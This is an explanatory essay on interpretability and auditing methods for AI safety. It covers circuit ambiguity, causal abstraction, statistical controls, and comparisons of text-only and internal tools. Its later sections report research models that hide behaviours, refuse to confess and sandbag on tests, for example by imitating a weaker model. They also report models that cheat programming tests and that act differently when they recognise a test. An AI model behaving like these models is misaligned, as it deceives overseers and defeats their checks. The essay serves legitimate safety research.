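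The necessity score also depends on the choice of M. Suppose M is the gap between the two logits, which is 2 for prompt A, and the reference value is again zero. Removing the first coordinate leaves a gap of −1, so its necessity is 1.5. The second coordinate has a necessity of −0.5, because removing it widens the gap in favour of "yes". Scores below 0 or above 1 are legitimate, but because they are possible, "50 percent necessary" has no plain meaning.

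Specificity depends on which control behaviours researchers think to test. Suppose switching off an attention head lowers a model's refusal score by 4 and its arithmetic score by 1. The head's specificity for refusal is the drop in refusal divided by the total drop, which is 4/5, or 0.8. If researchers also test translation and find a drop of 3, specificity falls to 4/8, or 0.5.

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a component's necessity and sufficiency scores with those of random components of the same size. This guards against mistaking general damage to the model for a specific role. It doesn't help much when a model has two ways of doing the same thing.

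### Several explanations that pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of such redundancy. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two internal nodes, A and B. The output is 1 if either node is 1, so it always equals X.

When X is 1, setting A to zero leaves the output at 1, because B still carries the signal. A and B therefore each have a necessity of 0, although the network fails if both are set to zero. Each node has a sufficiency of 1, so A, B and the pair all pass a test for circuits that reproduce the behaviour on their own.

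Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B. A better test is to give the network the input 0 but set one node to 1 by hand.

| Proposed circuit | Output equals X without the rest? | Predicted output if A is set to 1 | Predicted output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | – | 1 | 1 |

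Only the pair predicts both results. An engineer who accepted "A alone" as the explanation and disabled A would find the behaviour unchanged.

To find out how common such ambiguity is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then worked out which logical operations, such as AND or OR, each neuron could be carrying out. Each circuit had about 536 possible interpretations on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

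They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for activations that could represent the intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed a test in which the researchers swapped these activations between runs, and 159 ways of matching steps to activations passed perfectly.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for language models. But the ambiguity also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where 3,209 circuits reproduced the behavior of the last few layers.

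These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since a working circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous neuron count as two. Méloux and colleagues also tested circuits only for sufficiency. Requiring necessity too would exclude "A alone" and "B alone" in the example above, and they suggest checking what the components left out of a circuit do. They concede that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

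Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should seek a single correct account. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and researchers who split a network into coarse or fine features may likewise be answering different questions. This argument is persuasive for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't resolve the contradictions in the XOR results. Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of explanation fixed and still found accounts that disagree about what causes what.

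*Dead Salmons* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one the method returned, and looking for interventions that distinguish them. The interventions to try are obvious in the two-node network. In a language model, some pathways may be redundant only in certain contexts, so finding the right experiment can be harder than finding the circuit. Each new type of intervention also requires more data.

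### Maps that fit any algorithm

Swapping activations between runs is a demanding test, and Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction builds on it. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations so that intervening on either has corresponding effects. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

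A variable need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first train an alignment map φ that gives the activation new coordinates. They replace one block of these coordinates with the block from another run, then convert the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one block taken from φ(h_other))

The map φ is usually linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs have different activations at every layer and that, for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

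The toy model shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose prompts A and C have an even number of letters and B has an odd number, and a researcher proposes that the model answers by counting letters. A flexible map can memorise the three activations and attach the label "odd" to B's. When the researcher replaces this label with "even" from A's run, the map can convert the result to an activation that leads to "yes", such as (2, 1, 0). Every swap can give the answer that letter-counting predicts, even though only the map contains information about letters.

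Sutter and colleagues showed that a program can learn such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models and the Mary-and-John task from the patching experiments. Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, it reached 100 percent accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

In the largest model, which had 410 million weights, the ability appeared after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage. A linear map's results tracked the model's progress much more closely. A complex map can therefore seem to find an ability that the model lacks, which is the same danger that control tasks address for probes.

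Restricting the map to linear functions is the obvious remedy and seems to work fairly well here. But it assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps on one of their smaller networks, two intermediate results seemed to become much harder to find in the third layer, but with a non-linear map they found both results in every layer. They know of no principled way to decide how complex the map should be.

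Testing on unfamiliar data takes less work and needs no such assumption. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. The maps had otherwise worked on sentences outside the training data, so the test data must differ from the training data in whatever a map could have memorised.

### Dead salmons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 unrelated measurements each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, about 50 will.

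*Dead Salmons* reproduces the mistake with a randomly weighted BERT and film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, but a simple correction for multiple tests would remove these findings. Results are more troublesome when they are far better than chance but no better than those from an untrained network, as with the sparse autoencoder features that Heap and colleagues found in random models.

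The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on randomised copies of the model and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

If none of 100 copies matches the real model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

On this test, probes for sentiment on trained BERT comfortably beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. Layers that fail the test can still contain the information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. But the probe results at those layers don't show that the trained layers computed it.

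Another experiment kept a Pythia model's embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Predictions from the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation, and passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to 38 percent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so in this case training had added something beyond the embeddings.

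These checks take little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to get below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and controls such as shuffling the labels don't require a new model. They are also only a minimal requirement, because a trained network can outperform every random copy and still have 85 equally good circuits. Collecting more data can't distinguish circuits that make the same predictions.

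### Full understanding or success on tasks

How much of this evidence a safety team needs depends on what interpretability is supposed to achieve, and researchers disagree about that. Leo Gao defends the ambitious standard of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. This is a long-term bet that deep understanding will still apply when models change, while shallower methods may not.

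Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to share the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, but announced a change of course in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests, and measures progress towards it with a "proxy task" on a current model. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only if those fail.

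The change came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody could say how small it had to be or how much a given reduction mattered.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected probes built on a few autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, but it concludes that such work should also be judged by its results on tasks.

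The ambitious standard is stricter than the test in the XOR experiments because it requires necessity as well as sufficiency. But those two conditions alone are too easy to meet, since the entire network is always necessary and sufficient for its own behaviour, so the circuit must also be small enough to understand. It isn't clear that large models contain such circuits for the behaviours that matter.

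Nanda's team itself points out that a method can do well on a proxy task and still fail at the real one. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. *Dead Salmons* adds that a method that has found nothing can still score well on a practical benchmark if there is no randomised comparison.

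Other critics worry about how the pragmatic standard affects research. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, least of all within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require the extra effort of working with internals but must compete with text-only methods that don't. On this view, only work that improves a score survives, whether or not anybody understands the model better.

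That is a real risk, but proxy tasks can also test understanding. Nanda's team suggests using a mechanistic hypothesis to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, or asking researchers to uncover a goal that someone else trained into a model. A text-only method may do best at either task, in which case a company that only wants to filter dangerous requests should use it. Ruling out a hidden motive is harder because a company can't test every situation in which the motive might show, so it also needs some reason to think its method would work in the ones it didn't test.

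## Deciding whether a proposed safety method belongs

Safety teams usually learn about a new method from the people who built it, who may use "latent space" loosely. Five questions, asked in order, help to work out what the method does and how much its builders have shown:

1. What access to the model does it need?
2. Does it read or write activations, and if so, which model's?
3. Does it pass the substitution test?
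4. Does it claim that information is present, that the model uses it, that certain parts are the mechanism, or that an intervention controls behaviour? Is there evidence of that kind?
5. Does it do better than a text-only method?

The first test is access, because it can quickly rule a method out. Someone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't read or write the model's activations. But a method can need unusual access and still handle only text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages where the model considered whether it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Ordinary users can't edit a model's reasoning partway through,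 but the researchers changed only text, and the model computed its activations from that text as usual.

It matters which model's activations a method uses because many products contain several models. A chatbot may have a second model that checks its replies and a third that searches documents. A probe on the checking model reads that model's latent space but uses only text from the chatbot.

The substitution test checks the answer by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. It helps to apply the test separately to how engineers developed the method and to the finished product, since the results can differ.

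These answers decide whether a method belongs to the family. The questions about evidence and baselines concern whether it works, so they apply to text-only methods too. The baseline has to be a serious attempt. Prompting outscored most kinds of steering in AxBench, so beating a careless one-line instruction is weak evidence that a steering method works.

### Eight proposals

| Proposal | Access it needs | Activations it handles | Substitution test | Evidence it needs |
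|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system prompt said to "align the latent space" | Text | None | Fails | Better behaviour than with a plain prompt, and measured activations if the phrase is meant literally |
| An activation probe that flags deception | Activations | Reads the model's | Passes | Presence: few misses and few false alarms on realistic deception |
| A monitor of written reasoning | Text, including the chain of thought | None | Fails | Catches misbehaviour that the final answers hide |
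| A drift score from a separate embedding model | Text | Reads only the embedding model's | Fails for the chatbot | Agreement with people's judgement of how the replies changed |
| A steering vector found by trial and error | Ability to change activations | Writes to the model's | Passes | Control: works on new requests, and better than random vectors and prompts |
| A training loss on activations | Weights, activations and gradients | Reads the model's during training | Passes in training, fails in use | Control: holds up under new attacks, and better than ordinary fine-tuning |
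| An output filter whose categories came from autoencoder features | Activations in design, text in use | Reads a model's during design | Passes in design, fails in use | Catches more than a filter with categories that people wrote |
| An audit using activation descriptions | Activations | Reads the model's, writes to the describing model's | Passes | Presence: confirmation that doesn't rely on the descriptions |

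The probe and the monitor of written reasoning are easy to classify. The other six need more explanation.

The system prompt changes the model's activations, as every prompt does, but only by changing the input text. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain-computer interface that moves a muscle by outside stimulation instead of through the body's own motor control. In this analogy, a system prompt is more like asking the person to move, which may work very well. Even if the prompt's developers searched for it by comparing activations, they still deploy text.

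A drift score can mislead in both directions. If the score is small after a developer updates a chatbot, the embedding model represents the new replies as similar to the old ones, but the chatbot may compute them quite differently. Replacing the toy model with its twin, for example, would cause no drift. A new instruction to keep answers short could produce a large score while the weights stay the same, so a large score isn't evidence that the model has changed. To find out whether the activations have changed, a researcher has to run both versions on the same texts and compare the activations, allowing for the possibility that one version is only a rotated copy of the other.

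The steering vector found by trial and error belongs even though nobody can explain it. But an engineer who tries 200 random vectors on a small set of requests will probably find a few that look good by luck, which is the same problem as in the dead salmon study. The engineer therefore has to test the chosen vector on requests not used in the search, and also check what else it does to the model.

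Whether a training loss on activations counts as a latent-space method depends on whether the claim is about training or deployment. A company that uses one can accurately say that it trained its model with a latent-space method. It would be misleading to say that such a method is protecting users now, because the finished model just runs with its new weights. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm how the company trained the model, since the weights contain no record of the loss. They would need access to the training code or its documentation, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access and treat separately from access to the model.

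People will probably disagree most about the output filter. Suppose an autoencoder feature activates on texts about forged prescriptions, a subject the safety team had overlooked, and the team adds that category to a text classifier that screens the chatbot's replies. The filter is text-only, even though the idea came from activations, because the classifier's result depends only on the text of the reply.

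The team could instead run the autoencoder on the activations behind each reply and block the reply if the feature is active. That filter would belong, and it would fail in different circumstances from the text classifier. If a user asked for the answer in a cipher, the text classifier might miss it while the feature might stay active. But if the company replaced the chatbot with a new model, the autoencoder would need retraining, while the text classifier would keep working.

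The audit reads the model's activations, even though the auditor sees only sentences. Showing that the audit needs those activations requires a fair baseline. Apollo Research cites an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic used probes and a model that describes activations. Anthropic estimated the rate of unspoken test-awareness at 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness that the model expressed in writing. This is good evidence that the internal tools detect something the model doesn't write. It doesn't show that an auditor needed activations to find it, because a second language model might have flagged the same transcripts for looking like tests. A fair baseline would give that second model only the text.

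### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

A method can belong to the family without being good, and text-only tools have done better in some direct comparisons. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents describing the model. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

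An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the model's behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool.

One of the text-only tools is text completion, where the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Another is user sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A third is prefilling, where the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Each tool also came in a version where a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

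| Extra tool | Handles the model's activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

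The three tools with helpers outperformed all the others tested, including the internal ones. Activation oracles and a second kind of steering vector, built from prompts that bring out confessions, were the strongest internal tools. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

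One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with an autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 with either text completion or prefilling and a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

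The text-only tools may have done better partly because of how the models were trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, and continuing a document is close to what those models were trained to do. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had been penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

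The helpers wrote new prompts and could take hints from the agent, whereas the tools that read activations used 50 general prompts. Some of the gap in results may therefore come from better prompts, and an autoencoder might also have done better with the helpers' prompts.

A tool that finds the right evidence may still not help the auditor. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". The gap is a good reason to judge an auditing tool by what auditors discover with it, as well as by whether the answer appears in its output.

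### Putting words in a model's mouth

Prompting also did best in an earlier comparison. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built the three kinds of secret-keeping model that other researchers later used to test activation oracles. One kind hides a word, one follows a coded instruction, and one knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from each method's results.

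When the auditor asked about the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and autoencoders also improved on reading the reply alone, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, in which case its activations may contain nothing useful. When the auditor asked ordinary questions that the model had to use its secret to answer, internal tools helped in most settings. Almost no method revealed the hidden word unless the researchers also asked for it in another language or combined methods.

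Internal tools looked much better in an earlier draft of the paper, because the training data for two of the three kinds of model was so narrow that it biased the models' activations towards their secrets. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. This supports the worry that planted secrets can leave unusually obvious traces.

### The sandbagging games

In the examples so far, the right prompt could usually bring out the secret. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied a harder case at the UK's AI Security Institute. A model sandbags if it hides its abilities on a test. In the main game, one team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had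 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations for deception.

The second team got one model right out of five. It gave each of the three honest models at least a 91 percent chance of sandbagging, though these figures are probably exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers. One of the three was a copy of a small, trusted model with extra layers that did nothing. The team was also confident that only one model, code-named Cedar, was fit for release, but Cedar was a sandbagger. It had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest.

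Probes did better on Cedar. Their deception scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the second team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. It had some reason for doubt, because the first team had trained one honest model and the other sandbagger, Oak, to overuse double negatives, and double negatives set off the probes. The second team noticed this but couldn't correct for it. A later analysis found that Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

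Fine-tuning was the most successful method. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the team was able to train the models and did so on a single correct answer to a test question. Cedar's scores jumped, which revealed that it was sandbagging, and the team finished with two of the five models classified correctly. It ran out of time to try this on Oak's tool-use test, where a later analysis found that one example would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points, so a jump doesn't prove sandbagging.

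Because this was ordinary fine-tuning, the best method in the game required deep access and still lay outside the family.

Taylor and colleagues say that they can't estimate error rates from one team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game. The rules also favoured the probes, because the first team could train its models to fool text-based monitors but not internal ones, although earlier work had shown that models can be trained to fool internal monitors too. Cedar is still a useful example, since a probe gave a correct warning where extensive, careful reading and prompting had given none.

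Audits for hidden objectives also offer some support for internal tools, such as the natural language autoencoders that helped agents in Anthropic's auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game, by Marks and colleagues, in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward. But the number of successful teams doesn't show which tools helped them.

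The comparisons suggest trying prompts first, since they are simpler and often find more. Internal tools seem most worth the extra effort when a serious attempt to learn from a model's outputs reveals nothing, as with Cedar.

### How much outside auditors should see

Although text-only tools often do better, Casper and colleagues argue that companies should also give outside auditors access to a model's internals. Querying a model can reveal a failure but can't show that there are none, because nobody can try all the possible inputs. With access to internals, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause harm. They can also attack the activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Some of the best attacks on closed models were first developed on open ones, where the attackers had gradients.

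Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as one of their examples. An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservatives and liberals can only collect examples by querying it. Casper and colleagues say it would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the activations which side the user had declared. But a model's activations will nearly always contain what the user has just said, whether or not the model panders, so this test would rarely give the reassuring result. Erasing the information and checking whether the answers change would be more useful.

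The general case for giving auditors deep access is stronger than this example. Much of it concerns fine-tuning, gradients and documents rather than reading activations, and the sandbagging game is good evidence for the part about fine-tuning. An auditor may need deep access even if no interpretability tool turns out to be very good.

Apollo Research goes further. It wants evaluators to get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect that a model recognises tests or sandbags, along with any steering tools that the company uses in its own tests. Anthropic, for example, suppressed representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. An outsider without the same tools can't repeat that test. Apollo evaluates models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but this argument is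 hard to fault. It requires only that outsiders be able to check a result that a company relies on, whether or not internal methods are better in general. Apollo also says that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. That may be true, but the earlier work that Taylor and colleagues mention shows that training can defeat internal detectors too.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box querying as the necessary minimum for an informative audit, but leaves open when stronger access is needed. It points out that the results of querying reflect how the system would behave in practice. Querying also carries fewer risks than deeper access, and the same tests work on any model. Text-only tests can miss some risks, but internal tests can exaggerate others, since users of a closed model may be unable to cause a failure that appears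 under steering.

Companies also worry about secrecy and staffing. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters may learn how to get past them, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Safeguards against this take staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up.

Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. Auditors could use an interface that runs their analyses without giving them the weights. They could develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. They could also work at the company's offices, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues also argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies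 regularly hire from one another. They concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough. Some harmless-looking outputs, such as activations multiplied by weights, might let an auditor reconstruct part of the model.

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 report from the British defence think tank, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the report describes write access to a model's internals as especially dangerous, because an attacker could corrupt the model invisibly and permanently. Permanent damage comes from changing stored weights, whereas a steering vector added on an isolated copy has no effect after the run ends. A company could therefore let evaluators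 read and steer activations without letting them alter the model it deploys.

Time may limit an audit as much as access does. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the sandbagging game, 160 person-hours, a week's work for four people, produced one correct verdict.

For now, companies decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals, training data and internal test results as highly limited. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton listed conditions in response.

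European rules leave room for disagreement about how much access evaluators need. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these levels to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. In their scheme, an evaluator could observe activations at the "state of the art" level but could change them only at the "more innovative" level. Apollo Research thinks state-of-the-art tests for loss of control may already require steering, which involves changing activations.

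Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, along with their methods. How much a finding of "no sign of sandbagging" tells us depends on whether the team only read transcripts for a week or also fine-tuned the model on the test.
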